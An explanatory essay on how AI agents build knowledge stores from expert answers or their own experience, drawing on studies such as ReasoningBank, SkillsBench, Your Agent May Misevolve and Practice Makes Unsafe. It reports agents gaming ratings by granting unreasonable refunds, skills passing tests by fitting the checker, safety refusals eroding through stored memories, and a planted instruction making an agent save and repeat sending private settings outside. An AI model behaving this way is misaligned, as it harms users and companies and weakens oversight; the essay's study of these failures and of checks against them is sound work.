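The experts' perfect score calls for caution because He and colleagues do not explain how they established the correct answers. Experts had previously decided all these cases by hand, so the correct answers may be the experts' own decisions. If so, the experts score perfectly by definition, and ARIA loses a point whenever it rightly disagrees with them.

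Between the budgets of 50 and 3,121 questions, each extra question added only about a minute of handling time. If that minute includes the expert's work, the experts were checking a proposed answer that came with reasons, not repeating the full 12-minute review. People in other studies missed many errors when they checked answers this way, so these experts may have too.

The test used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and a newer model might make fewer errors both with and without an expert. The cases are private, so outsiders can't easily repeat the test. Six of the eleven authors work for ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. ByteDance has since put ARIA into use, but that isn't independent evidence that it works well.

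### Asking for a verdict, a reason or a rule

Suppose the desk's system asks about a shipment of damaged laptop batteries. The expert could give a verdict ("hold"), a reason ("damaged cells can catch fire in transit") or a rule ("hold any lithium battery declared as damaged"). The verdict helps only with nearly identical shipments, while the rule also covers damaged batteries from phones and power tools. The reason might help with recalled batteries, which the rule doesn't mention, but the system has to infer that they pose a similar risk.

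Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé (2022), in *A Framework for Learning to Request Rich and Contextually Useful Information*, trained an agent to choose between kinds of information while finding its way through simulated buildings. In unfamiliar places, it succeeded up to seven times as often with help as without it. This comparison shows the value of help in general more than the value of choosing the right kind.

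He and colleagues tested the kind of question more directly by removing parts of ARIA, with a budget of 100 questions.

| Version | True matches missed | False matches |
|---|---|---|
| Full ARIA | 26 | 3,010 |
| Asks only for verdicts | 32 | 3,340 |
| No self-questioning | 29 | 3,130 |
| No handling of conflicts | 31 | 3,360 |
| No preference for recent entries | 26 | 3,110 |

When ARIA asked only for verdicts, it raised about 330 more false matches than the full version and missed six more matches, though the six could be chance. With the same budget, a simpler method that asked when confidence was low missed 31 matches and raised about 3,250 false ones, slightly fewer of each than the verdict-only version. ARIA's advantage over the simpler method therefore seems to come mainly from asking for rules and reasons, and less from choosing better moments to ask.

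But experts take longer to write rules than to give verdicts, and a limit on the number of questions can hide this. A second experiment therefore counted a verdict as one unit, an explanation as two and a summary of the rules as three. ARIA had to sort 13,101 contract clauses into 41 types. With 500 units it got 57.8% right, about the same as the low-confidence method with 2,000 units (57.9%). With 2,000 units it got 63.6% right. However, the expert in this experiment was a language model, so its answers weren't subject to fatigue, and its verdicts came from the dataset's answers.

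At the desk, writing rules saves time even if only one rule in nine prevents a later question, assuming each rule takes 77 seconds to write, as the pathologists' rules did, and each question takes 12 minutes.

The system can also draft the rules and have an expert correct them. *What Should an LLM Know?* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) tested this with nine specialists on eight problems, ranging from database settings to life expectancy. A language model proposed 61 rules. The specialists accepted 47, changed 8, rejected 1 and were unsure about 5. Each specialist exchanged six to ten emails with the researchers, and most replies were one to three lines long. With the corrected rules, the method reached the top group on seven of the eight problems, compared with six for the model without them. But a simple search program with no language model or expert also reached the top group on seven.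 Designers should check whether a simpler method does as well before asking experts.

*Agent Gym* (Ghiasnezhad Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) adds a test before the expert approves a rule. The expert describes a mistake in ordinary language, and a language model drafts a rule to correct it. A program checks that the rule applies to the case with the mistake, then runs it on a sample of other cases. If the rule also applies where it shouldn't, the model narrows it, up to three times. The expert then receives any remaining unwanted matches with a warning. Like the comparison with cornerstone cases in ripple-down rules, this check is only partial. Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues, who work at Google Cloud, built a version for processing invoices but give no accuracy results.

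### Reporting a gap after the work is done

A system can also wait until someone has solved the problem and then point out what was missing from the store. D'Antonio and Xie (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, tried this with a team of eight engineers at Amazon Web Services. The team kept a runbook, a set of documents explaining how to diagnose and repair faults in its software. For the first eight weeks, an agent read the runbook and commented on each new support ticket. For the next nine weeks, after each ticket closed, it also compared the engineers' repair with the runbook, reported any gap and suggested an edit, but only people could change the runbook.

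D'Antonio and Xie are optimistic, though their weekly figures are less encouraging than their summary. They admit that their measurements do not prove the system led to more or better edits.

| | First 8 weeks | Next 9 weeks, with gap reports |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 77 | 155 |
| Runbook edits | 28 | 21 |
| Edits per 100 tickets | 36 | 14 |
| Average days to close an automatic alarm | 4.2 | 4.7 |

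Edits became less frequent after the gap reports began, though the reports may not have caused this. There was no comparison team, the engineers had twice as many tickets, one fault could set off several alarms, and the runbook may already have covered the most common problems. But in the busiest week of the second period, the engineers made only two edits for 27 tickets, and a gap report does not help unless somebody has time to act on it.

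In one example from the study, a reviewer rejected an edit in which the agent recommended checking a log file that did not exist in that part of the system. In another, an internal software library caused a new kind of fault, and the agent retrieved a loosely related page that did not help. An engineer solved the problem and wrote a new page. D'Antonio and Xie say that review kept all incorrect information out of the runbook, but they could only know about the errors somebody noticed. They also advise against letting an agent read its own earlier suggestions, because it may treat a wrong one as evidence for repeating it.

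People can report gaps too. In a customer-support trial described in *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), staff marked missing knowledge while they worked. They also recorded which of two draft replies was better, whether they had used a suggestion and why, and whether the retrieved documents were relevant. The system's answers became 8.4% more helpful, and it got better at finding the right documents. The trial measured the effect of all four kinds of feedback together, so the results don't show how much the gap reports contributed.

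### Wrong, conflicting and outdated answers

When a system stores an expert's answer, it also stores any mistake in it. Suppose experts answer 500 questions a month and get 1% wrong, which leads to five wrong decisions. If the system turns each wrong answer into a rule and applies it to 20 later cases, it makes 100 more wrong decisions.

Such a rule is hard to discover because it makes the system confident, so the system doesn't ask the questions that might expose it. ARIA checks for conflicts only when a new answer arrives. The desk could instead have a second expert, who hasn't seen the original answer, recheck the rules that decide the most cases.

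An answer can also be right for one case but misleading as a precedent. In another of ARIA's examples, an expert accepts several differences in the spelling of an Arabic name, partly because of the company's existing records on that individual. ARIA saves the answer with the spelling differences but without the records, so it could later accept the same differences when the name belongs to a stranger. Asking the expert what would have changed the answer might prevent this.

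Experts may disagree. Srinivasan and Menzies gave the same draft rules to two specialists on software projects. Under one rule, more changes to a project's requirements would probably increase costs and idle time. One specialist accepted it, and the other said it depended on the size of the change. The disagreement did no harm here, since both sets of rules typically led to the same final settings. At the desk, a disagreement could decide whether a shipment leaves the country. If a system treats the latest answer as correct, its policy will depend on who was on duty last. The system should ask the two experts to settle the question, so it needs to record who gave each answer.

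Answers also go out of date without anyone contradicting them. The runbook team had no way to find old advice, and some of the engineers suggested regular checks against the software's current behavior. Agent Gym's designers plan to flag rules that have not applied to any case for some time, but have not built this yet. The flag would also pick out the desk's racehorse ruling, so it should lead to a review rather than automatic deletion.

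Records kept with each entry make these problems easier to fix. ARIA records whether an entry came from a person or the system. *HiLSVA* (2026) describes an assistant for scientific visualisation that saves a date and a confidence score with each entry, but keeps people's feedback in the same store as its own reflections. Agent Gym records who approved a rule, when, for which cases, and which section of the written policy it relates to. It also backs up all the rules before each change, and people can switch a rule off without deleting it. When a new regulation replaces an old one, the desk could use records like these to find every entry based on the old one and send those entries to an expert before the next shipment arrives.

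## Letting the system write its own store

A self-teaching system doesn't need an answer from an expert, but it has to determine whether its own answer was right. At the screening desk, such a system would save 12 minutes of expert time on every new case.

*Voyager* (2023) describes an early system of this kind, an agent that played Minecraft without human help. It picked its own goals, wrote short programs to reach them, and ran the programs in the game. A separate component, the critic, then checked the result. *VoyagerVision* (2025), which builds on the same design, explains that the critic caught shortages, such as too little iron for an iron sword, and impossible goals, such as a copper sword when the game had none. If a program worked, the agent saved it in a library and could reuse it in later programs. If it failed, the agent tried again using the critic's comments. The agent could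 also use its library to solve new tasks in a new Minecraft world.

Success is easy to check in Minecraft, because a sword is either in the agent's inventory or not. More recent agents use much the same loop for tasks where success is harder to judge.

### One lesson, from first attempt to reuse

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a store for agents that use websites and repair software. The store starts empty, and no person answers questions or marks results. In one example, a shopper asks for the date of their first purchase on a site. An agent without the store looked only at a table headed "Recent Orders" and gave the date of the latest purchase. The agent with the store answered correctly because it had retrieved a lesson from an earlier task. Steps 1 to 4 below are those of the real system, applied to an invented earlier task.

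1. **Attempt.** A shopper asks how much they spent in March. The agent adds up the orders in the "Recent Orders" table and reports the total.
2. **Judge.** The same language model reads the question, the agent's actions and the final web page, and labels the attempt a success or a failure. Here it notices that the table doesn't go back to March, and labels the attempt a failure.
3. **Distil.** The model writes up to three lessons. After a success it explains what worked, and after a failure it explains what went wrong and how to avoid it. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of advice. This one advises opening the complete order history before answering questions about past orders.
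4. **Index.** A program turns the shopper's question into a list of numbers and saves it with the lessons and a record of the attempt.
5. **Retrieve.** A shopper asks about their first purchase. The program finds the most similar stored question and adds its lessons to the agent's instructions.
6. **Reuse.** The agent opens the full history, finds the earliest order and gives the right date. The model then judges this attempt too, and adds new lessons to the store.

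Many such loops have a seventh step, in which the system revises or deletes old entries. ReasoningBank leaves it out and only ever adds.

Retrieving more lessons does not always help. On 187 shopping tasks, an agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 39.0% of the time without a store, 49.7% with lessons from the single most similar past task, and 44.4% with lessons from four past tasks. The drop with four may have occurred because some of the lessons were irrelevant or conflicted with each other. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports a related problem with instructions written by people. Agents did substantially worse when they had to decide for themselves which instructions to load than when someone told them to load the right ones.

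Keeping lessons from failures helped. When the store held only lessons from attempts that the model had judged successful, the success rate on the shopping tasks was 46.5%, about three percentage points lower than when the store also held lessons from failures.

### How much the loop improves results

Ouyang and colleagues tested ReasoningBank on 684 website tasks and 500 software faults.

| Task and model | Success without a store | Success with a self-written store |
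|---|---|---|
| Websites, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 48.8% |
| Websites, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 53.9% |
| Websites, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 46.3% |
| Software faults, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 38.8% |
| Software faults, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0% | 57.4% |

The agents improved with every model but still failed roughly half the tasks. They also needed fewer steps, so the total text processed rose by only about 4%, even with the extra work of judging and writing.

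These gains are surprising given how often the model misjudged its own attempts. On the shopping tasks, its verdicts were right 72.7% of the time. In the worked example, a wrong verdict at step 2 could have produced the opposite lesson, that the "Recent Orders" table is enough. Yet when Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of different quality, the agent's success rate was similar for any accuracy between 70% and 90%, possibly because many lessons are general advice, such as using a site's filters, which is useful even if the model misjudged the attempt it came from. The desk's entries would be rulings on particular goods, so a wrong verdict there would probably do more harm.

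*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a system depends on knowing whether it was right. Its method, ACE, divides the loop into three roles, all played by the model DeepSeek-V3.1. The first attempts the task, the second draws lessons from the attempt, and the third turns the lessons into short entries. An ordinary program then adds the entries to the store and removes near-duplicates. Each entry has counters for how often the model has marked it helpful or harmful.

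The researchers tested ACE with and without access to the correct answers. In some tests it built its store beforehand from practice tasks, and in others it learned as it worked through the test. AppWorld is a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps, and its scores are the average of four completion rates. Formula consists of financial calculations. In FiNER, the model labels each item in financial reports with one of 139 types.

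| Test | No store | Built beforehand, with answers | Built beforehand, without answers | Built while working, with answers | Built while working, without answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 42.4% | 59.4% | 57.2% | Not reported | 56.1% |
| Formula | 67.5% | 85.5% | 83.0% | 76.5% | 78.5% |
| FiNER | 70.7% | 78.3% | 71.1% | 76.7% | 67.3% |

In AppWorld, ACE did nearly as well without the answers as with them. The agent there writes code, and code that fails usually produces an error message, which gives the agent some feedback. In FiNER, the model labels figures in financial reports, and a wrong label produces no error message. Without the answers, learning as it worked made the model worse at FiNER than having no store.

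That drop is only 3.4 points and could partly be chance, since ACE scored two points higher on Formula without the answers than with them. But without the answers, an older method called Dynamic Cheatsheet also scored below the model with no store on both financial tests. The screening desk resembles FiNER more than AppWorld, because a wrongly released shipment produces no error message.

### What decides that an answer was right

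A self-teaching system can get its verdicts from several sources, and each lets different mistakes into the store.

| Source of the verdict | When it works | Mistakes it lets into the store |
|---|---|---|
| Program tests | A program can check the result | Solutions that pass only because they fit the test, and errors in the test itself |
| Reward from the environment | The result is visible soon afterwards | Lucky successes, and harm that appears later or elsewhere |
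| User ratings | The user can tell a right answer from a wrong one | Answers that are wrong but convincing or convenient |
| The model's own judgement | The model knows enough to notice its mistake | Errors that come from the same gap in its knowledge |

Program tests are usually the strictest of these. *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses them to control every change to an entry. Each entry is a "skill", a document of instructions for a type of task. The agent tries a batch of practice tasks with the current document. A second model analyzes the successes and failures and proposes a limited number of small edits. The agent then tries a separate set of tasks with the edited document, and the program keeps the edits only if the score goes up. Rejected edits go on a list so that the second model can avoid proposing them again.

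To use this method, the desk would need experts to supply test cases with known answers. Two hundred cases at 12 minutes each would take 40 hours. The test would cover only the kinds of goods in those cases, so a ruling the system wrote on an entirely new kind of goods could pass simply because no test case involved them.

A system can also pass a test without learning much. In *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), one agent wrote instructions for a fresh agent to use on the same task. In the clearest success, the task was to fix a visually unstable web app. The instructions named the faulty components and every element that the checking program inspected. The second agent passed, but the instructions would have been little help with any other app.

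Environment rewards work well in games, where the result is usually visible at once. But the desk might wait months to hear from a foreign customs office that a shipment was illegal, and in most cases it would never hear. If the system counted silence as success, it would save nearly every wrong release as a good precedent.

User ratings depend on what users know and want. Exporters would presumably rate a quick release above a hold, whether or not the release was correct. Users with no such interest can still be misled, like the people who accepted a web agent's wrong answers because its process looked reasonable.

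Finally, the model's own judgement is easy to obtain and always available. Suppose the desk's system answers its 500 new cases a month and gets 100 wrong, and its judge is 72.7% accurate on both right and wrong answers. The judge would then approve about 27 of the wrong answers and reject about 109 of the right ones. In practice it would probably approve more of the wrong ones, because self-questioning cannot supply knowledge that the model lacks.

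### Comparing human-written and self-written entries

The most direct comparison of human-written and self-written skills comes from *SkillsBench*, which has 87 tasks in fields such as finance, science and software, with a program checking each result. Human-written skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. Li and colleagues also tested self-written skills on three of these combinations. One agent wrote instructions for a task without solving it, and a fresh agent then attempted the task with those instructions.

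| Software and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Human-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The self-written skills led to worse results than having no skills in all three. Li and colleagues read some of the runs and found that bad advice was only part of the reason. In 10 of the 12 runs they examined with Codex and Gemini CLI, the second agent never opened the instructions. With Claude Code, writing the instructions sometimes used up the attempt before the second agent produced anything.

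When agents did use the instructions, they tended not to question them. In one task, an agent had to work out the mass of a part from a 3D scan. The self-written instructions stated as fact that the scan was in millimetres and included a program to convert the units. Both agents that received them ran the program and reported a mass wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The human-written skill for this task warned against assuming millimetres. But ten days after these runs, someone changed the test to accept the millimetre reading too, so the example is clearer evidence of uncritical reuse than of a wrong entry.

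The comparison also favours human-written skills because the organisers rejected tasks where skills made no measurable difference and chose skills from the top quarter for quality. Even so, human-written skills lowered the success rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. The self-writing agents had to write their skills before trying to solve anything, whereas ReasoningBank and ACE learn from attempts. The size of the deficit is also uncertain. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, cites an earlier version of the benchmark in which self-written skills scored only 1.3 points below no skills. Neither version found that self-written skills helped on average.

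The results are very different when a system can test what it writes. Yang and colleagues compared four conditions with GPT-5.5. A model wrote the "untested" documents in the table in a single attempt.

| Test | No document | Human-written | Self-written, untested | Self-written, with tested edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions by searching | 77.7% | 81.8% | 80.9% | 87.3% |
| Spreadsheets | 41.8% | 72.9% | 43.2% | 80.7% |
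| Questions about office documents | 33.1% | 66.9% | 51.7% | 72.1% |
| Reading scanned documents | 78.8% | 90.1% | 89.6% | 91.2% |
| Mathematics | 37.6% | 38.4% | 40.0% | 66.9% |
| Simulated household tasks | 83.6% | 91.8% | 93.3% | 95.5% |
| Average | 58.8% | 73.7% | 66.5% | 82.3% |

With tested edits, the self-written document beat the human-written one on every test, though only by about a point on scanned documents. Untested self-written documents were much less reliable. With the older GPT-5.4, one reduced the score on office documents from 50.0% to 20.4%, while the human-written document raised it to 59.3%. Human-written instructions could also do harm, and with GPT-5.4-mini they lowered the score on household tasks from 73.1% to 56.7%.

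These results are at least as much evidence about testing as about who does the writing. People might also have done better if they could have tested their instructions on the same examples and kept only the edits that helped. The self-written documents still depended on outside knowledge, because scoring the tests required correct answers.

*CoEvoSkills* (2026) makes a stronger claim for self-written entries. It reports that its agents' skills overtook human-written ones within five rounds when the agents revised them with help from a separate language-model session acting as a checker. It suggests that instructions natural to people do not always suit how agents work. The result does not directly contradict the table from *SkillsBench*, because the agents in *CoEvoSkills* could revise their work and some of the tasks were different. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) points out that the benchmark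 has since changed, so scores from different versions are not comparable.

### When a model rewrites what an expert wrote

A system that writes its own store may also revise the entries that experts contributed. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of revision, without any feedback, in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*. They gave six models skills written by experts and told the models to find problems and improve the text. Each model then kept rewriting its own latest version, for 30 rounds in all, and an agent built on the same model used the results.

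On the *SkillsBench* tasks, the average success rate fell by 7.1 points after the first rewrite and by a total of 14.6 points after the thirtieth. About half the loss came from the first rewrite, which matters because few designers would order 30 in a row. On a test of medical calculations, accuracy fell from 89.7% with the expert's text to 78.7% after 30 rewrites, below the 81.1% the models scored with no text.

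To find out what had gone missing, Guo and colleagues asked each model to write ten documents on the same topic without seeing the expert's. They then split the expert's text into items and checked how many of the ten documents contained each one. An item found in all ten had an 84% chance of surviving 30 rewrites, compared with 23% for an item found in none. The models had kept what they would have written anyway and dropped most of what only the expert knew.

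Guo and colleagues then put the lost items back. On the *SkillsBench* tasks, restoring the items that only the expert had supplied recovered most of the lost performance, about twice as much as restoring the others. They also kept the expert's text unchanged but marked the items that the model would not have written itself, and added an instruction for the agent to follow them. This raised the success rate by 4.8 points over the unmarked text.

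A single rewrite can also erase most of a store. Zhang and colleagues describe a system that rewrote its whole store after every task. After 60 tasks, the store contained 18,282 tokens (words or parts of words), and the system's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the store to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the system had achieved without a store. ACE avoids this by adding and updating individual entries.

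A designer can reduce both risks by letting the system add entries but not change those that came from experts. At the desk, this would protect the rulings that matter most for new cases, since those are the ones experts had to supply when the system could not.

### What people can still see and correct

A store written in text has a large advantage over learning that changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. People can read a text entry, edit it, delete it or restore an earlier version. Finding and removing a single lesson from a model's weights is harder. Zhang and colleagues suggest that experts could remove text entries that are outdated or incorrect, or that the law requires an organisation to delete.

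How much of this people can do depends on how much the system writes. SkillOpt's finished documents are 300 to 2,000 tokens long and result from one to four accepted edits, so a reviewer could read one in a few minutes. ReasoningBank saves up to three lessons per task and never deletes any. If the desk's system did this for its 500 new cases, it would write up to 1,500 entries a month, which would take up to 25 hours to read at one minute each. If it did this for all 10,000 cases, reading the entries would take up to 500 hours, five times as long as an expert would need to decide the new cases.

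Reading the store also does not show how the agent will behave, because the agent may not open what is stored there, as happened with instructions in *SkillsBench*. ReasoningBank partly addresses this by telling the agent to state, at each step, whether it will use each retrieved lesson. A reviewer who finds a wrong decision can then look for the entry behind it, although the agent's statement may not reliably report what influenced the decision. Deleting that entry prevents further use but doesn't recall shipments the desk has already released.

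The greater loss for oversight is that the system stops asking questions. With the invented detector at its middle setting, selective asking would send an expert 450 new cases a month. The expert would answer each question and also learn that something had changed, for instance that a manufacturer had started putting encryption chips in its routers. The expert could then warn other offices or ask for a clearer rule. A self-teaching system might handle all those routers correctly without anyone at the desk knowing that they existed.

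Some designs let the system write its own entries but keep a person involved. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) describes VibeTrace, which turns a person's corrections to a programming agent into updates to the agent's skills. This works when someone is already watching the agent, as programmers often are. The desk's system could instead send an expert a short notice, without waiting for a reply, whenever it writes an entry for a case that nothing in the store seemed to fit. The same detector would trigger 830 notices a month. Reading them at one minute each would take about 14 hours, compared with 166 hours for answering 830 questions.

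Experts might stop reading the notices carefully after a while, as people did with permission prompts. And the 50 false fits would produce no notice.

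## Checking what a system has taught itself

Suppose the screening desk's system screens a router with a new encryption chip, wrongly releases it, and saves the release as a good example. The next such router closely resembles the first, so the system retrieves that entry, copies the decision and saves a second wrong entry. If it retrieves the four most similar entries each time, after four mistakes all four will support releasing the fifth router.

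### How one wrong entry becomes many

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that the more closely a task resembled one stored in an agent's memory, the more closely the agent's answer resembled the stored answer, whether or not that answer was right. They tested three agents, one that wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one that planned a car's path, and one that identified attacks on networked devices.

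Each agent started with 100 to 180 entries and worked through 1,200 to 2,400 tasks, under four rules for what to save. The table shows how often each agent succeeded.

| What the agent saved | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Answers that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
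| Answers that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Saving everything was worse than saving nothing, though only slightly for network attacks. Saving only what the language model approved helped a great deal with hospital records, but it made the driving agent do worse than saving nothing. The last row represents a human reviewer who never makes a mistake, so real reviewers would probably achieve less.

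To confirm that stored errors were responsible, Xiong and colleagues reran the driving task with the same retrieved examples but with correct answers. The agent did better from the start. Under the two weaker rules, saving everything and saving answers that a language model approved, the gap between the two runs widened as the agent kept saving its own mistakes.

Reusing an entry makes reviewing it more valuable and missing a fault in it more expensive. If the desk's system applies an entry 200 times, one 12-minute review covers 200 decisions, or 3.6 seconds per decision. But if the reviewer misses a fault, the system makes 200 wrong decisions, which cost $120,000 at the hypothetical price of $600 each.

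Automatic deletion is only a partial remedy. Xiong and colleagues tried deleting entries when the tasks that used them tended to go badly. When the program judged those tasks against the correct answers, deletion raised the success rate on all three tests, by up to four percentage points. When a language model judged them, deletion lowered the success rate from 37.0% to 34.0% in driving and from 60.7% to 53.1% on network attacks, because the model sometimes deleted good entries.

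In the same study, deleting entries that the agent rarely retrieved shrank the stores by 60% to 85% and lowered the success rate by at most 1.5 points. An average like that would hide the loss of rarely needed entries, such as the desk's racehorse ruling.

### Drift without an obvious mistake

A store can mislead a system even when every entry in it is accurate. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" for cases where an agent's self-improvement takes an unintended and harmful direction, which can happen without an attacker.

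Shao and colleagues' main example is a customer-service agent that saved its conversations along with customers' ratings. They simulated 100 rounds of conversation and tested the agent on ten requests after every tenth round. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly got much worse. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. The saved record was accurate, since the customer had received a refund and been pleased, but the lesson the agent drew from it was bad for the company.

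This was one simulation with ten test requests, so it is weak evidence about how suddenly such changes usually happen. A larger test used 40 situations in sales, service, medicine and finance, with past experiences that the researchers wrote by hand. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, often repeated what had earned good feedback instead of doing what the person or company needed. In one case, the agent told someone with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. None of the models behaved this way without stored experiences.

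Shao and colleagues found drift in four parts of a self-improving agent.

- **Memory.** A coding agent refused 99.4% of harmful requests at first. After it had collected strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks, it refused 54.4%.
- **Tools.** Eight models wrote small programs for one task and reused them in a second task where security mattered. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks involved something unsafe. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records, then used it on medical records, where it left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients.
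- **Workflow**, the sequence of steps through which a system produces an answer. One system adjusted its own workflow to get better at programming, and its refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow made three attempts and picked one, and the picking step tended to prefer the most detailed answer even when the detail made it more harmful.
- **The model itself.** Models that trained on problems they had set themselves became less safe on every test, and did so gradually.

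*MemEvoBench* (2026) supports the finding about memory. It reports that agents gave harmful answers much less often when the memory they had built up was removed. The pattern was similar with a more realistic memory system.

Simple instructions reduce the problem but don't solve it. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. In the 40 situations, a similar instruction reduced the average share of unsafe answers from 71.8% to 51.4%.

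Reading entries one at a time would not reveal the problem with the refunds. The desk would also need to run a fixed set of cases after each batch of new entries, as Shao and colleagues did after every ten rounds. If it ran them only once a month, a sudden change could affect thousands of decisions before anyone noticed.

### Written, retrieved, followed

An unsafe procedure that a system writes for itself does harm later only if the system saves it, retrieves it for a later task, and follows it. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao et al., 2026) measures each of these steps separately. In its opening example, an agent follows an instruction to send private settings to an outside address and saves the routine as the standard way to set up a project. When a later user asks only for the standard setup, the agent sends that user's private settings too.

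The researchers tested 21 combinations of four agents and several methods for writing skills, which are instruction documents like those tested in *SkillsBench*. Each combination worked through 525 tasks, in 25 sequences of 21. In each sequence, the system learned from 18 tasks, then did three harmless ones in a new session that kept only the store from the earlier work.

Half of the learning tasks were deliberately harmful, so the results do not measure how often this happens in ordinary use. When the researchers replaced those tasks with harmless ones, the average rate of harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%.

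| What happened | Combinations, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| The system wrote at least one unsafe entry | 21 |
| It retrieved an unsafe entry for a later harmless task | 19 |
| The later harmless task ended in harm | 15 |

A second language model independently judged the same results and counted 14 in the last row instead of 15. An assessor who looked only at the last row would pass six combinations whose stores all contained unsafe entries. These combinations could still use those entries on a different task.

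Measuring usefulness would not have exposed the problem either, because learning increased the share of harmless tasks completed in 15 of the 21 combinations. It also made harmful tasks more likely to be completed in 17 of the 21.

In two combinations that Mao and colleagues studied more closely, three harmful tasks raised harm in the new session by 19 percentage points, and another six tasks raised it by only six more points. The unsafe step stayed in the entry alongside the useful ones even when harmless tasks were mixed into the same batch of learning.

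The unsafe steps were also hard to recognise. A language model rated how legitimate each one looked, from 1 (blatant) to 5 (fully disguised). Most combinations averaged close to 4, meaning only a reviewer with security in mind would be likely to object.

### Checks before the system saves an entry

For example, the system at the desk wrote itself the entry "Release this manufacturer's routers as ordinary office equipment." The entry was right for the case that prompted it, but it is wrong for routers with the new chip.

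The first check is a record of each entry's origin. The desk should save the date and source, as it would for an expert's answer, along with the case behind the entry, the older entries the system consulted and the version this entry replaces. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of such stores, notes that methods for undoing a change or limiting its effects need an explicit record of versions. *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (2026) describes a simple arrangement in which old versions stay on disk for inspection but the agent loads only the latest. The program logs every decision to accept or reject an entry and allows at most 50 active entries. Keeping these records takes some storage and very little of anyone's time, but the desk has to start before anything goes wrong because it can't easily reconstruct them afterwards.

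The second check is to test each new entry before saving it. A program runs the system with and without the entry on cases with known answers, and rejects the entry if results get worse. *SKILL.nb* (2026) uses fixed acceptance checks instead of a language model's assessment, which can vary between runs. The main burden is the time experts spend preparing the test cases. The router entry will still pass if none of those cases involves an encryption chip.

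A test can also reward the wrong thing. SkillOpt, one of the methods in Mao and colleagues' study, tested each edit but counted finishing a harmful task as a success, so the test could favour edits that made the agent better at causing harm. By the main judge's count, SkillOpt carried no harm into the new session with any of the four agents, but its test would not have prevented such harm.

The third check is a review of the text. In Mao and colleagues' system, SafeEvolve, a language model reads each proposed entry and its record of origin, gives the entry a risk score between 0 and 1, and marks any unsafe passages. A second step may delete those passages or narrow a rule that is too general, but may not add anything. At the desk, this step might narrow the router entry to the one router model in the original case. SafeEvolve accepts the edited version only if it still works and has a lower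 risk score, and it makes at most two attempts.

This takes a few calls to a language model for each entry. Its weak point is that if both attempts fail, the original entry still goes into the store, with the risk score attached. The desk could instead hold such entries until an expert has looked at them.

### Checks while an entry is in use

Some faults appear only later, such as when a stored procedure goes out of date. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, calls this "skill drift" and cites work in which testing procedures under live conditions caught failures that reading them had missed.

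Risk-weighted retrieval, the fourth check, makes the system less likely to use a doubtful entry. SafeEvolve ranks entries by estimated usefulness minus risk. Suppose the router entry has usefulness 0.8 and risk 0.5, and a narrower entry has 0.6 and 0.1. Their scores are 0.3 and 0.5, so the narrower entry ranks first. SafeEvolve counts a harmful result against every entry the agent had retrieved for the task.

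The method can remove good entries only because they were retrieved with a bad one. It also needs information about harm, which at the desk would have to come from experts rechecking a sample of decisions.

Quarantine, the fifth check, takes an entry out of use without deleting it. A second version of the system, SafeEvolve-UP, lowers an entry's rank after its first risky use, quarantines it after repeated risky use, and retires it after repeated harm or a confident judgement of high risk. At the desk, quarantining an entry would send its cases back to an expert, who would spend 12 minutes on each. If the entry normally handled 20 cases a month, that would take four hours a month.

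A system also needs a way to handle uncertain cases. *SimSkill* regularly checks its whole store for conflicts, outdated references and duplicates. When the evidence for a change is too thin, the program records the issue for later instead of guessing, which is sensible if somebody reads the recorded issues.

The sixth check is to replay known good tasks. SafeEvolve-UP does this before an edited entry replaces the original, to make sure that removing an unsafe step has not broken the useful ones. The desk could also replay its reference cases on a schedule to catch entries that have gone out of date. *Skill-V* (2026) builds in repeated testing by treating each entry as a claim that later experience can disprove. The computing time costs little, but experts have to update the reference answers whenever the regulations change. Otherwise the replay will reject a correct new entry because it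 doesn't match an outdated answer.

### Rolling back a bad entry

After someone deletes the router entry, they still have to deal with the wrongly released shipments, the records the system saved of those releases, and any new entries it may have written based on those records. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call it "error reproduction" when an agent acts on a faulty rule, later draws lessons from a record of what it did, and writes the same fault into a new rule.

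A thorough rollback therefore takes several steps.

1. Switch off the faulty entry, but keep it for the record.
2. List every decision for which the system retrieved it.
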